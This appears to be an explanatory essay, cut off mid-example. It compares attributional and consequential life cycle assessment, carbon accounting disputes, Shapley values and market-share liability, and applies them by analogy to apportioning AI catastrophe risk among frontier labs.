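# Judging one AI lab's contribution to AI risk: its share of the total or the difference it makes

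## The dispute in life cycle assessment

A frontier lab is a company that develops some of the world's most capable AI models. Many researchers, including some at the labs, think such models carry a risk of serious harm, through misuse or through a loss of human control. One lab's part in that risk can mean either its share of the total or how much the total would change if the lab acted differently, say by pausing or by never having started. These two measures can give very different answers. By one simple rule, a lab with a fifth of the industry's output is responsible for a fifth of the risk. But closing that lab might make almost no difference to the total if rivals would immediately take on its customers and staff.

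Environmental researchers in the field of life cycle assessment have argued over the same two questions about products since the early 1990s. Their literature deals with things like detergent and electricity, so applying the distinction to AI labs is an analogy. It needs some care because nobody can measure AI risk at its source, as they can with emissions from a chimney.

### One method, two questions

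A life cycle assessment (LCA) adds up the environmental burdens of a product from raw materials through manufacture and use to waste. An LCA of a carton of milk would cover the cattle feed, the methane from the cows, the dairy's electricity and the disposal of the carton. Analysts state the result per "functional unit", a fixed amount of service such as 100 hours of light at a given brightness, so they can compare products that do the same job. A carbon footprint is an LCA that counts only greenhouse gases.

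According to Gillenwater (2023), in *What is Greenhouse Gas Accounting?*, life cycle assessment (LCA) dates from the late 1960s, and interest in it grew in the early 1990s. Disputes grew too. Ekvall (2020), in *Attributional and consequential life cycle assessment*, writes that almost from the start different LCAs could contradict each other, and that practitioners disagreed about which data to use and how to treat processes with several products. In 1993 Bo Weidema complained that the published guidance neglected markets. He thought an inventory of burdens should reflect, as far as possible, what actually happens when somebody acts on the study. Over the following years researchers came to accept that there were two kinds of LCA, which went by various names. The names that lasted, "attributional" and "consequential", came from a 2001 workshop on electricity data in the United States.

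Two pairs of definitions are in wide use. Ekvall prefers the pair from a much-cited 2009 review by Finnveden and colleagues, in which attributional LCA describes the "environmentally relevant physical flows to and from a life cycle and its subsystems" and consequential LCA describes "how environmentally relevant flows will change in response to possible decisions". The other pair comes from a 2011 report by the United Nations Environment Programme and the Society of Environmental Toxicology and Chemistry (UNEP/SETAC). In that report, an attributional model links and divides up processes "according to a normative rule", while a consequential model includes activities to the extent that they are expected to change when demand for the product changes. Because the UNEP/SETAC definition makes the attributional rule normative, somebody has to choose it, and a different rule gives a different result.

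An attributional assessment estimates what share of a total burden belongs to one product or actor, and a consequential assessment estimates how a decision changes the total. A figure in the Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Market information in life cycle assessment*, which Weidema wrote in 2003, illustrates the difference with two circles, each standing for all the world's environmental burdens. The analyst cuts a slice out of the first circle for an activity such as car driving, and looks at how the second circle changes when car driving is added or taken away.

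### Average and marginal electricity

Nearly every product uses electricity somewhere, and much of the methodological argument has been about how to count it.

The attributional analyst multiplies the product's electricity use by the average burden per kilowatt-hour of the system that supplies it, but must first decide where that system's boundary lies. Many guidelines recommend the national average when the supplier is unknown. Ekvall points out that Sweden trades power on a Nordic market that is becoming North European, and that transmission limits can also split the country into a northern and a southern system. A contract for wind power would justify using figures for wind alone. Each boundary gives a different average, and no measurement could show which is right.

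The consequential analyst wants to know what the power system does differently because of the product. For a small user this is a marginal effect, meaning a change in the total small enough for effects to be proportional to its size, so that a single figure per kilowatt-hour will do. (A future fleet of electric cars would be too big for that. It would have an incremental effect, where the figure per kilowatt-hour depends on the size of the change.)

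Ekvall uses expected value to argue that even the lights in one house affect which power stations companies build. The chance that the house tips a decision to invest is tiny, but the power station at stake is huge, so the expected effect is one kilowatt-hour of yearly capacity for each kilowatt-hour of yearly demand. This reasoning requires capacity to respond to demand, and sometimes it doesn't. Ekvall suspected that a change in Swedish electricity use around 2020 might have had no effect on new investment, because northern Europe already had more capacity than it needed and wind and solar were growing for reasons of policy and business strategy.

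The theoretically correct procedure is to run a model of the energy system twice, with and without the extra demand, and take the difference. In practice, the difference depends heavily on assumptions about fuel prices and policy many years ahead. Ekvall, after three decades in the field, concludes that nobody knows how a small change in demand affects the system, or is likely to find out.

Using the average can lead to the wrong choice. Norway and Sweden have little fossil power, so an attributional study there makes each kilowatt-hour look nearly clean. Its results can imply that efficient appliances hardly matter, and that homes should use electric heat pumps instead of district heating from gas-fired plants that also generate power. Ekvall thinks a consequential study would be unlikely to support either conclusion, because electricity that Swedes save or generate can displace dirtier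 generation elsewhere on the connected grid.

### Heat and power from one plant

The same disagreement arises when one process makes two products. Ekvall's example is a combined heat-and-power plant in Sweden, which burns the same fuel to supply both electricity and district heating. An assessor has to decide how much of the plant's emissions to count in the footprint of a flat it heats.

An attributional study divides a plant's emissions between heat and electricity in proportion to a property they share, such as energy content or price. For example, a plant might emit 60 tonnes of carbon dioxide while delivering 200 megawatt-hours of heat and 100 of electricity (invented figures). Dividing by energy assigns 40 tonnes to heat and 20 to electricity. If electricity sells for twice as much per megawatt-hour as heat, dividing by revenue assigns 30 tonnes to each. Ekvall sees some merit in using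 price, because expected profit is usually the reason the plant exists. Whichever property the analyst picks, the two shares add up to the plant's 60 tonnes.

A consequential study expands the system to include whatever else changes. Suppose demand for heat determines how much the plant runs. More heating then also means more electricity, which displaces power from elsewhere. The study assigns all 60 tonnes to the heat and subtracts a credit for the displaced power. If a coal plant emitting 0.9 tonnes per megawatt-hour cuts its output, the credit is 90 tonnes and the heat's total is minus 30 tonnes. If the displaced power came from a gas plant emitting 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour, the total is plus 20. If it came from a wind farm, the credit is negligible and the total stays at 60.

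A result of minus 30 tonnes cannot be a share of a total. It means that the world emits less with the heating than without it, which is useful for a decision-maker to know. If the heat is a by-product that the operator would otherwise discard, buying it doesn't change how much fuel the plant burns, so the study should leave out that fuel's emissions.

The two methods are uncertain in different ways. The attributional results of 40 and 30 differ because two analysts chose different rules, while the consequential results of minus 30 and plus 60 differ because of a fact about the grid that is hard to find out.

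### Why marginal figures do not add up

Brander, Burritt and Christ (2019) give the clearest demonstration of the limits of a consequential figure in *Coupling attributional and consequential life cycle assessment*. They imagine a market in which four products serve the same need. The products enter production in a fixed order, and each reaches full capacity before the next one starts. Customers want 45 units in all.

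| Product, in order of entry | Units made | Emissions per unit (kg) | Total (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 | 50 |
| B | 10 | 7.5 | 75 |
| C | 15 | 6 | 90 |
| D | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| All four | 45 | 7 (average) | 315 |

Buying a unit of A, the cleanest of the four, adds 10 kg to the world's emissions, even though making that unit emits only 5 kg. The maker of A already sells everything it can produce, so when a new customer takes a unit, an existing customer has to buy something else, and only the maker of D can produce more. The same holds for a new purchase of B or C. Assigning this marginal figure to all 45 units gives a total of 450 kg, but producing them emitted only 315 kg.

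Both figures are correct, and 10 kg is what a buyer should know before buying one more unit. The mistake is to add up the marginal figures. Figures are additive if those for all contributors sum to the total, which some authors call the 100% rule. Average shares are additive by construction, since 45 times 7 kg is 315 kg. Marginal figures sum to the total only by chance, and their sum can be too low as well as too high. If customers in this market wanted only 30 units, the marginal product would be C, at 6 kg, and 30 times 6 kg is 180 kg, slightly below the true total of 185 kg. Credits for displaced production, like the one for the heat-and-power plant, create a further gap between the sum and the total.

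Brander and colleagues accept that some consequential results can be added together. A consequential study of a detergent can be added to one of waste water treatment, as long as the second study takes the first decision as given. But consequential results can't be summed over all the products in the world, which is a problem for anyone who has to keep total emissions under a limit. The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), which sets standards for corporate climate targets, derives these from a global carbon budget. One estimate of the budget for holding warming to 2°C was 550 to 1,300 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between 2011 and 2050. The targets are meant to keep total emissions within the budget if every company meets its own, and consequential figures can't be used for that purpose.

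Researchers disagree about whether attributional figures must add up. *Attributional & Consequential Life Cycle Assessment* (Schaubroeck, Schaubroeck and colleagues, 2021) adopts the UNEP/SETAC definitions and treats additivity as a requirement, so the analyst must check for double counting and partition every process that has several products. *Six areas of methodological debate on attributional life cycle assessment* (Finnveden, Arvidsson and colleagues, 2022) lists this requirement, known as the 100% rule, among six common claims that it describes as misunderstandings or sometimes incorrect. Reinout Heijungs co-wrote both papers, so the two sides overlap. The definitions may explain part of the disagreement. Figures that only describe flows need not sum to the world's total, but a rule for dividing up a total more or less implies that the shares will. In practice, the figures often don't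 add up. Gillenwater finds "rampant duplicative counting" in corporate carbon reports, where several companies count the same emissions as theirs. The makers of an attributional scheme therefore have to build in additivity by agreeing on one rule and enforcing it.

### The exchange of 2014

Plevin and colleagues started the best-known round of the argument in 2014 with the article *Using Attributional Life Cycle Assessment to Estimate Climate-Change Mitigation Benefits Misleads Policy Makers*. Brander and colleagues trace the exchange. Plevin and colleagues argued that a rational decision needs an estimate of the total change it will cause, which an attributional study does not aim to provide. A government that subtracts one fuel's footprint from another's therefore has no grounds to expect emissions to fall by the difference. Wenzel had made much the same argument in 1998 and concluded that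 consequential LCA was the only proper kind, but Plevin and colleagues accepted attributional figures for normative purposes, such as allocating responsibility for harm.

Dale and Kim, and separately Suh and Yang, replied that the economic models behind consequential studies may predict change badly. Brandão and colleagues argued in another reply that attributional figures still have proper uses, such as product labels and checks on regulatory compliance. Labels and compliance need shares because a regulator has to be able to check a figure against the company's own records, and it would be strange if a firm fell out of compliance because a power station in another country had closed.

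Plevin and colleagues granted that the models are uncertain, but answered that this uncertainty accurately reflects what anyone knows about the consequences and is therefore relevant to the decision. They would prefer a policy that does good under every plausible scenario to one that does not. This is sound advice where such a policy exists. Ekvall is less hopeful, warning that a consequential study that reports its full uncertainty will seldom reach a clear conclusion, which makes it useful to people who want to cast doubt on a good measure.

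The objection about models seems weaker than it first looks. It shows that a consequential estimate may be poor, but not that an attributional figure is a better one, because the attributional figure estimates a different quantity. Ekvall gives the strongest version of the objection. As the analyst adds detail, an attributional study converges on an exact answer to its own question, but a consequential study may not converge, since one more causal link can reverse the result. Ekvall allows that if the result keeps reversing, consequential studies might steer decisions in the right direction no more often than attributional ones do. How often that happens is an empirical question, and the replies of 2014 did not settle it. In 2018 Weidema and colleagues turned the debate to what social responsibility requires, and the paper by Brander and colleagues responds to them.

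### The fight over electricity in the Greenhouse Gas Protocol

The dispute now has financial consequences. Most corporate carbon reports follow the Greenhouse Gas Protocol (GHG Protocol), a set of accounting standards. Two nonprofit organisations run it jointly: the World Business Council for Sustainable Development and the World Resources Institute. The Protocol's "Scope 2" covers emissions from the electricity, steam, heat and cooling that a company buys. Since 2015 the rules have required two Scope 2 figures. The location-based figure uses the average emissions of the local grid. The market-based figure is based on the company's contracts, so a firm that buys enough wind certificates over a year can report very low emissions even if its data centres ran on gas-fired power through many windless nights.

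GHG Protocol's *Public Consultation Scope 2* (2025) proposed tightening the second figure by requiring large companies to match their consumption, hour by hour, with clean power from sources that could plausibly deliver to the place of use. The document keeps Scope 2 attributional and says consequential estimates "have value but address different questions" and belong in a separate report.

Large technology companies took opposite sides. Google has campaigned for hourly accounting since 2020 and Microsoft since 2021, according to *A Fight Over Big Tech's Emissions Has the Greenhouse Gas Protocol Caught...*, which called the proposal a considerable win for both. Apple, Amazon and Salesforce signed a joint letter against mandatory hourly matching and local delivery, according to OneStop ESG's *48 Companies With $4.7 Trillion Revenue Warn GHG Protocol Scope 2 Rules*. *Big Tech may fall short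 of green energy targets* lists Amazon, Salesforce, Microsoft, Google and Meta among the Protocol's past financial backers.

The opponents' main argument is about consequences. DecarbonFuse quoted John Powers of Schneider Electric, another signatory, as saying that the changes would "steer capital away from the most impactful and achievable action" open to voluntary buyers. The clothing company Patagonia, in Insurance Journal's *Apple, Amazon Push Back on Stricter Emissions Reporting Rules* (2026), predicted a "chilling effect" on investment in renewable energy. These claims are about how total emissions would change, but the companies use them to oppose a rule for dividing emissions up. Gillenwater wrote in 2023 that people keep trying to choose rules for the inventory by asking which would reward good actions, when the inventory is meant to assign responsibility. Many supporters of the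 proposal reason in the same way. GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026) identifies two "theories of change" among the respondents. Some want low barriers so that more companies buy clean power, and others want strict matching so that companies' purchases finance new plants. Worland's *Carbon Accounting May Be the Most Important Climate Fight You've Never Heard About* (2026) covers only the attributional half of the dispute, because it presents the whole fight as one over who is responsible for each ton of emissions.

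The consultation closed in January 2026 with nearly 1,100 responses. OneStop ESG's *GHG Protocol Scope 2 Revision* (2026) reports that 70% of the 909 respondents who addressed hourly matching gave it little or no support, and that only 12% of responding companies were in favour. These figures reflect the views of the companies that would bear the cost more than the merits of hourly matching, since companies, industry groups and consultants made up 62% of all respondents. The Protocol had also said beforehand that the consultation was not a vote.

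Consequential accounting was received no better when the Protocol asked about it separately. GHG Protocol's *Consequential Electricity Sector Emissions Impacts* (2026) summarises 185 responses. Many respondents valued the approach for directing investment to where it has most effect, and many of those wanted it as a complement to the attributional inventory. The proposed formula multiplies electricity by a marginal emission rate, and 63% of the 133 respondents who judged it rejected it. Many complained about the burden of collecting hourly data, and many objected that the formula would count the emissions a project avoids but not those a company's own consumption causes.

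Two of the other worries follow from the logic of the method. One is the additivity problem, since a utility, a buyer and the owner of a battery might each claim the same avoided tonne of emissions. The other concerns changes in the baseline, the course of events with which an action is compared. If clean projects succeed and the grid improves, and analysts recalculate the baseline every year, each project appears to achieve less and less. Several respondents proposed fixing the baseline once, at the start of a project.

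So far the Protocol has responded by dropping the search for a single number. The Greenhouse Gas Management Institute's *What is GHG Accounting?* (2025) had argued that no one emissions figure can serve every purpose. In a March 2026 white paper, GHG Protocol (2026) set out four statements for consideration: a physical inventory, a market-based inventory, an impact statement and a set of indicators other than emissions. The physical inventory would remain, and the impact statement would contain the consequential estimates. In July the Protocol's standards board asked its experts to work on several market-based approaches that reflect the different theories of change.

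Hourly matching is meanwhile advancing outside the GHG Protocol. Wright (2026) reports in *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate '100% renewable' tariffs* that the SBTi will require major energy users to disclose how closely their consumption matches renewable generation hour by hour. Google already tracks its clean energy hourly with time-stamped certificates, as Stauffer (2026) describes in *A smarter way to track and buy clean energy*. The GHG Protocol will take longer. It plans to consult on a draft of its new corporate standard in the second quarter of 2027 and to publish the final text, jointly with the International Organization for Standardization, at the end of 2028.

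## Dividing the total risk among labs

An attributional assessment of AI risk needs a total to divide, a boundary that settles who gets a share, and a rule for dividing. An invented industry of three labs makes the choices easier to follow. Labs A and B are careless and C is careful. Suppose somebody knew the chance of an AI catastrophe over the next ten years for every combination of labs:

| Labs in operation | Chance of catastrophe |
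|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| A alone, or B alone | 10% |
| C alone | 4% |
| A and B | 12% |
| C and either A or B | 11% |
| All three | 13% |

A and B together pose a risk of 12%, well short of 20%, because the catastrophe can happen only once and the two labs would mostly cause it in the same ways. (Two unrelated risks of 10% would combine to 19%.)

The total to divide is the 13% with all three labs present. Nobody knows the figure for the real industry, and defining it requires choosing which harms to include, over what period, and from what date to count each lab's contribution. The starting date alone can greatly change the result. In *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability*, Callahan and Mankin (2025) estimated the economic damage that fossil fuel companies did through extreme heat between 1991 and 2020. A company with 5% of the world's emissions caused losses of $4.2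 trillion if the count starts in 1850, $3.3 trillion if it starts in 1977, the date of ExxonMobil's first reported successful projection of global warming, and $2.5 trillion if it starts in 1990, around the time scientists reached a consensus on climate change. Callahan and Mankin leave the choice to lawyers, judges and juries. An assessor of AI labs would similarly have to decide whether to count research that a lab published before most people took the danger seriously.

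### Who gets a share

Labs depend on chip makers, cloud companies and investors, and most misuse also requires a user. Any of these could be assigned part of the risk.

Dividing the risk by hardware ownership would produce strange results, such as giving Oracle a larger share than Anthropic. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing capacity ("compute"), notes in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Epoch AI also found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

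Counting the users of compute instead requires deciding which uses belong in the total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five best-resourced labs used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI used 10% to 15%. The rest probably went to smaller developers, freely downloadable models, and uses such as picking posts for an Instagram feed. If the total includes all of these uses, OpenAI's share is less than half what it would be among the five labs alone.

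Even a single lab's compute can be hard to count. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models in its own data centres for its own customers. OpenAI gets some of the revenue but has no operational control over the chips. Counting these chips would raise OpenAI's compute by around 25%, and perhaps by as much as 50%.

Callahan and Mankin faced the same kind of choice with oil. They assigned each company the emissions from producing its fuel and from burning it, so the exhaust from a driver's car is assigned to the company that extracted the oil. This is defensible, but if the shares must sum to the total, the same emissions can't also be assigned to the driver. If a criminal used a lab's model to make a weapon, the criminal, the lab, the cloud company and the chip maker might all appear responsible for the whole harm. An assessor who wanted shares that sum to the total would have to pick one of them or split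 the harm among them.

### Four rules, three leaders

The simplest kind of rule gives each lab an average share, dividing the total risk in proportion to some measure of size. The choice of measure changes which lab has the largest share.

Epoch AI estimates that in December 2025 OpenAI had computing power equivalent to 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's lab 1.00 million and SpaceXAI 0.62 million. Dividing the risk among these five alone in proportion to compute would give them about 28%, 26%, 19%, 16% and 10%. OpenAI's lead is doubtful because the estimate for DeepMind ranges from 1.0 to 2.5 million, as outsiders don't know how Google splits its chips between DeepMind and everything else.

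Anthropic is ahead of OpenAI by revenue, with about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 to OpenAI's $10 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). But the two companies calculate revenue differently. When a cloud company sells access to Anthropic's models, Anthropic counts the whole sale as revenue, whereas before 2026 OpenAI counted only 20% of such sales, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains. Google is hard to rank by revenue. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) gives $127.6 billion for Google's parent company and $30.7 billion for its cloud business, but most of the first figure comes from search and other services, and the second includes rented servers as well as AI models.

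OpenAI leads again when labs are compared by users. ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in October, according to 孙 (2026), in *曝OpenAI三季度收入突破670亿*, while Google's Gemini app had just passed 1 billion monthly users, according to Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*. Google led in late October when labs were compared by their most capable model, with Gemini 4 Carbon at the top of one AI index. Such a lead may last only weeks, so a lab's share of the risk could collapse when a rival releases a better model.

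Each rule fits a different view of where the danger comes from. The number of users makes sense as a measure for someone worried about misuse. Compute suits someone worried about models that don't exist yet, because labs use it for research as well as to serve customers. Someone who thinks only the most advanced model could escape human control might assign nearly all the risk to whichever lab has it. The reason to use revenue is that it shows who profits, which is similar to Ekvall's reason for dividing a power plant's emissions by price.

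None of these measures reflects how careful a lab is. If A, B and C are the same size, each gets a third of the 13% total risk, or 4.3 percentage points, even though C alone would pose less than half the risk that A alone would.

### Removing labs and adding them

An assessor who wants to reward care can work from the risks themselves, for example by subtracting the total risk without a given lab from the total with all the labs. This leave-one-out difference is 13 − 11 = 2 points for A, 2 points for B, and 13 − 12 = 1 point for C.

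C now rates better than the careless labs, as it should. But the three differences sum to 5, so 8 of the 13 points aren't assigned to any lab. Removing either A or B lowers the risk only a little because the other remains and poses most of the same danger.

The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, avoids this gap. A contributor's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the total across every order in which the contributors could join. Three labs can join in six orders. If they join in the order A, B, C, then A adds 10 percentage points of risk, B adds 2 and C adds 1.

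| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| A, C, B | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| B, A, C | 2 | 10 | 1 |
| B, C, A | 2 | 10 | 1 |
| C, A, B | 7 | 2 | 4 |
| C, B, A | 2 | 7 | 4 |
| Average | 5.5 | 5.5 | 2 |

The averages sum to 13. They have to, because the additions in every row do.

For larger numbers of labs it is quicker to group together the orders in which a lab joins the same set of predecessors. Write v(S) for the risk when only the labs in the group S operate. The Shapley value of lab i, out of n labs, is then

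φ(i) = Σ [s! (n − s − 1)! / n!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every group S that does not include i, and s is the number of labs in the group. The fraction with the factorials is the proportion of orders in which exactly the labs in S come before i. For C it is 1/3 when nobody has joined yet, 1/6 when only A has, 1/6 when only B has, and 1/3 when both have. So C's value is 4/3 + 1/6 + 1/6 + 1/3 = 2, as in the table.

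### A positive share and a negative effect

Now suppose that C also makes its rivals more careful, perhaps because customers come to expect the safety tests that C runs. This lowers the risk with all three labs from 13% to 11%. Every other figure stays the same, so A and B without C still pose a risk of 12%.

When C joins last, it now lowers the risk from 12% to 11%. Its additions over the six orders are −1, 1, −1, 1, 4 and 4, which average 1.33 points. A and B get 4.83 each, and the three values sum to 11. C therefore has a positive share of the risk, but closing C would raise it by one point.

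The two figures are consistent because they involve different comparisons. The Shapley value divides up the difference between an industry of three labs and no industry at all. Much of C's value comes from the 4 points it would add as the only lab, which counts in the third of the orders where C comes first. But A and B do exist, and only the −1 describes what happens when C closes and they carry on.

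C's Shapley value would become negative only if its influence brought the three-lab risk below 7%. If the risk were divided by size instead, C's share could never be negative. With a third of the industry's compute, C would be assigned 3.7 of the 11 percentage points, however much good it did.

The leave-one-out differences don't help divide the blame among the labs. They are 0 for A, 0 for B and −1 for C, so they sum to −1, while the total risk is 11%. Treating them as shares would also imply that A and B, the two careless labs, contributed nothing to the risk, even though closing both would lower it to 4%.

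### Credit for the past and choices about the future

Sempere argues in *Shapley values* that people who want to do good should use Shapley values instead of asking what would have happened without them. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz invented calculus at about the same time, so the world would still have had it if either one had not existed. A leave-one-out calculation therefore gives each of them no credit, while the Shapley value gives each half. In Sempere's AI example, ten people replicate GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and make it freely available, but the first release does all the damage. Each can truthfully say that the harm would have happened anyway, but the Shapley value assigns each a tenth of it.

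The mathematical case for the Shapley value is that it is the only rule with all four of these properties. The values sum to the total. Contributors who make the same difference in every situation get the same value, and one who never makes any difference gets zero. A contributor's values for two separate projects add up to its value for the projects taken together.

Sempere also argues that people should use Shapley values to choose their actions. Alice and Bob each have $1,000. Together they can fund a project that needs both donations and produces 15 units of benefit, or each can fund a separate project that produces 10. Suppose each wants to maximise the difference they make. If the other has joined the joint project, each will stay with it, because it would fail without their donation and so they can claim all 15 units. Under Shapley values, each gets credit for 7.5 units from the joint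 project or 10 from a separate one, so they would choose the separate projects and produce 20 units in total.

*Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* (Davidmanheim, 2023) defended the same position with an example of three vaccine programmes, each with an independent 50% chance of success. Each programme has a 12.5% chance of being the only one to succeed. If each funder counts only that 12.5%, all three may decide their programme isn't worth funding, and nobody gets a vaccine.

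A commenter, tobycrisford, replied that this changes the problem halfway through. The 12.5% figure is right only if the other two programmes are certain to go ahead. If their funders are also undecided, each programme matters more than that, and the funders should talk to each other.

The same commenter showed how Shapley values can mislead. Suppose success is worth 8, and each attempt costs 2 and again has a 50% chance of success. After costs, one attempt is worth 4 − 2 = 2 on average, two are worth 6 − 4 = 2, and three are worth 7 − 6 = 1, so the third attempt is a waste. But with three possible participants, each has a Shapley value of a third of a unit. Because that is positive, all three go ahead if they decide by Shapley value. Another commenter, Vasco Grilo, answered that a positive value shows only that acting is better than doing nothing, and that funders should compare it with their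 other options. That doesn't fix the problem if the cost of 2 already reflects the best other use of the money.

Davidmanheim accepted that Shapley values are sometimes the wrong tool, and endorsed the philosopher Toby Ord's suggestion to apply them when the other parties' decisions are still "live". In the altered three-lab example, if A and B are committed to staying whatever C does, C would make the world more dangerous by treating its share of 1.33 points as a reason to close. If none of the labs had started yet, they could compare the total risks directly and try to agree on the lowest. The totals are 0% with no labs, 4% with C alone and 11% with all three, so the labs wouldn't need Shapley values for that either. The reply's arithmetic seems right to me.

 

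Using the Shapley value to assign credit and blame requires a risk estimate for every possible combination of labs, so three labs require seven estimates and ten require 1,023. Sempere points out that analysts can approximate the calculation when there are many contributors. The harder problem for AI labs is that all but one of these estimates would describe an industry that doesn't exist. Shapley values add up to the total, as attributional figures should, but they depend on the kind of guesswork that makes consequential figures uncertain.

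The shares also depend on who counts as a separate party. If A and B merged and their combined risk stayed at 12%, C's value in the original example would rise from 2 to 2.5 points, although C had done nothing. If the calculation also includes a single chip maker that all three labs need, the chip maker gets 8.1 of the 13 points, A and B get 2.1 each, and C gets 0.75. Sempere found a similar effect with a charity that sends out vaccination reminders. Treating the government that provides the vaccines as ten organisations instead of one cut the charity's value from 250,000 people vaccinated to about 45,000.

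### Market share in court

American law has an example of dividing responsibility by size. Judith Sindell's mother took DES, a synthetic hormone prescribed to prevent miscarriage, and Sindell alleged that the drug had given her a malignant tumour years later. About 200 companies had made DES, and she couldn't find out which one had made her mother's pills.

A plaintiff normally has to show that the defendant caused the injury. California's courts had already made an exception in a case where two hunters fired carelessly towards a man and one of them hit him in the eye. Each hunter was liable for the whole injury unless he could show that the shot wasn't his. But Sindell's appeal involved only five of the 200 companies, so the company responsible might easily not have been among them.

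Mosk (1980), writing for a four-to-three majority in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories*, held that Sindell had to sue the makers of a "substantial share" of the DES that her mother might have taken. Each maker would then pay a share of the damages equal to its market share, unless it proved that it had not made the pills her mother took. One company had already got out of the case by showing that it made no DES until after Sindell was born.

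The rule works because every company used the same formula. Over thousands of cases, a company's market share should therefore be a fairly good estimate of its share of the injuries. A company that sold a tenth of the DES probably caused about a tenth of the injuries, even if nobody can say which ones. Paying 10% of every claim costs it about as much as paying a tenth of the claims in full.

Richardson, dissenting, objected that a company might have to pay a plaintiff it had very probably never harmed. He also complained that the majority had not said how large a share had to be to count as "substantial". Callahan and Mankin note that some jurisdictions have since limited the use of market-share liability.

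The rule applies to AI labs only by analogy, and the analogy is weak for catastrophes. The labs' models are not identical, and C's are safer than A's. Investigators may well be able to tell whose model was involved. Errors also cannot average out if a catastrophe happens only once. The rule might fit better for harms that are numerous and hard to trace, such as fraud with AI-written messages, provided the models were about equally easy to misuse.

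The judges also considered making every company liable for the whole industry's harm. An earlier court had allowed this for six makers of blasting caps, who followed common safety standards and had left part of their safety work to a trade association. Mosk thought 200 drug companies were too many for that approach, and the government had largely set their standards. Frontier labs are few, like the makers of blasting caps, but a plaintiff would still need evidence that the labs jointly controlled the risk.

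### Oil companies and heatwaves

Callahan and Mankin chose leave-one-out differences because courts often ask whether an injury would have happened "but for" the defendant's actions. They ran a simple climate model with all the world's emissions, then again without one company's. They converted the difference in global temperature into a difference in temperature on each region's five hottest days of the year, then used past data on heat and economic growth to estimate the income lost. They estimated that Chevron's emissions caused 0.025°C of warming by 2020 and $1.98 trillion in losses, with a 90% range of $0.79 to $3.57 trillion.

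The separate estimates for the five largest emitters sum to $9.4 trillion, close to the estimate of about $9 trillion for removing all five at once. Unlike the figures for the three labs, these nearly add up, because losses rise almost linearly with emissions, at $834 billion for each percentage point of the world total.

When harm does not rise linearly, the amount attributed to each contributor depends on the order in which contributors are added or removed. Suppose harm equals the square of emissions and two companies emit one unit each. The first company adds 1 and the second adds 3, for a total of 4. A leave-one-out calculation treats each company as the last to arrive, so it assigns 3 to both, and the sum of 6 is too high. In the three-lab industry the sum is too low, because a lab that arrives last adds less than one that arrives first. The Shapley value averages each lab's contribution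 over all possible orders, so the contributions add up to the total.

One could use the historical order instead, but labs would disagree about whether that was fair. If A had been the first lab and B the second, A would be assigned 10 points and B only 2, though they are equally careless.

The climate study also holds the oil market constant, so it leaves out replacement, the extent to which others do what one actor refrains from doing. If Chevron had never existed, other companies would probably have sold some of the same oil. The $1.98 trillion is therefore an estimate of the damage from Chevron's emissions, not of how much richer the world would be if Chevron had never existed. Calculating a leave-one-out figure for an AI lab would require a similar decision, as part of choosing a baseline, about whether the remaining labs take over its customers and staff.

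Courts have made little use of such figures so far. As of May 2025, only a small fraction of climate lawsuits worldwide had succeeded, and none of those had led to liability damages, according to Insurance Journal's *Scientists Tally Oil Majors’ Climate Damage With Eye to Legal Liability* (2025).

### What shares are good for

Shares are most useful when the total is set by other means. A court that has already assessed the damages, or a government that wants to raise a fixed sum, needs only the proportion that each party should pay. As long as the proportions are reasonable, it makes little difference to either that nobody knows whether the risk from AI is 13% or 1%.

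Levies are the clearest case. Vermont has passed a "polluter pays" law for fossil fuel companies, the first of several such bills in American states. Suppose a government wanted A, B and C to pay a total of $100 million a year for safety research. If it divided the levy by Shapley value in the original example, A and B would pay $42 million each and C would pay $15 million. If it divided the levy by size and the labs were equally large, each would pay $33 million.

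The Shapley division rewards C for its care, but the labs would dispute the estimates behind it. By contrast, auditors can check revenue or compute against a company's records, once the government has settled questions like which company counts sales made through cloud providers. A workable compromise might be to charge labs by compute and give a discount for safeguards that outside auditors have verified.

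The government could reasonably require C to fund safety work even in the altered example, where C's presence lowers the risk. C still earns money in an industry that poses an 11% risk of catastrophe, and its Shapley share would be $12 million of the $100 million. But if the levy drove C out of business, the risk would rise to 12%, so the government would need a consequential estimate before setting the rate.

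## Estimating what changes when one lab acts

A consequential estimate compares a future in which a lab does something with one in which it doesn't, and only one of them will happen. Life cycle analysts have a fairly standard way to build such comparisons, and economists have a formula for the part that concerns competitors. Both methods were made for goods like coal and electricity, so applying them to AI labs is again an analogy.

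### The steps of an estimate

Suppose a lab is deciding whether to cancel a new data centre. The data centre would let more people use its model, and a few of them would misuse it, causing 100 serious incidents a year. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

The analyst first specifies the decision, including what the lab would do instead. Cancelling the data centre and returning the money to investors has different consequences from cancelling it and spending the money on safety research.

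The baseline is the future in which the lab builds the data centre, not the world as it is today. If misuse of AI is growing quickly, there will be more incidents next year than this year even if the lab cancels the project, so a before-and-after comparison would make cancelling look harmful.

| Effect of cancelling | Incidents per year |
|---|---|
| Direct effect | −100 |
| Replacement by rivals | +60 |
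| Other changes in what people do | −10 |
| Change in the total | −50 |

The direct effect is 100 fewer incidents. But some of the customers go to rivals, and 60 incidents happen there. The analyst then adds the effects of whatever else the decision leads people to do. In Ekvall's example, investing in a fairly new energy technology can improve it and so attract further investment, sometimes with very large effects. A cancelled data centre might similarly slow the growth of the chip industry a little and prevent another 10 incidents.

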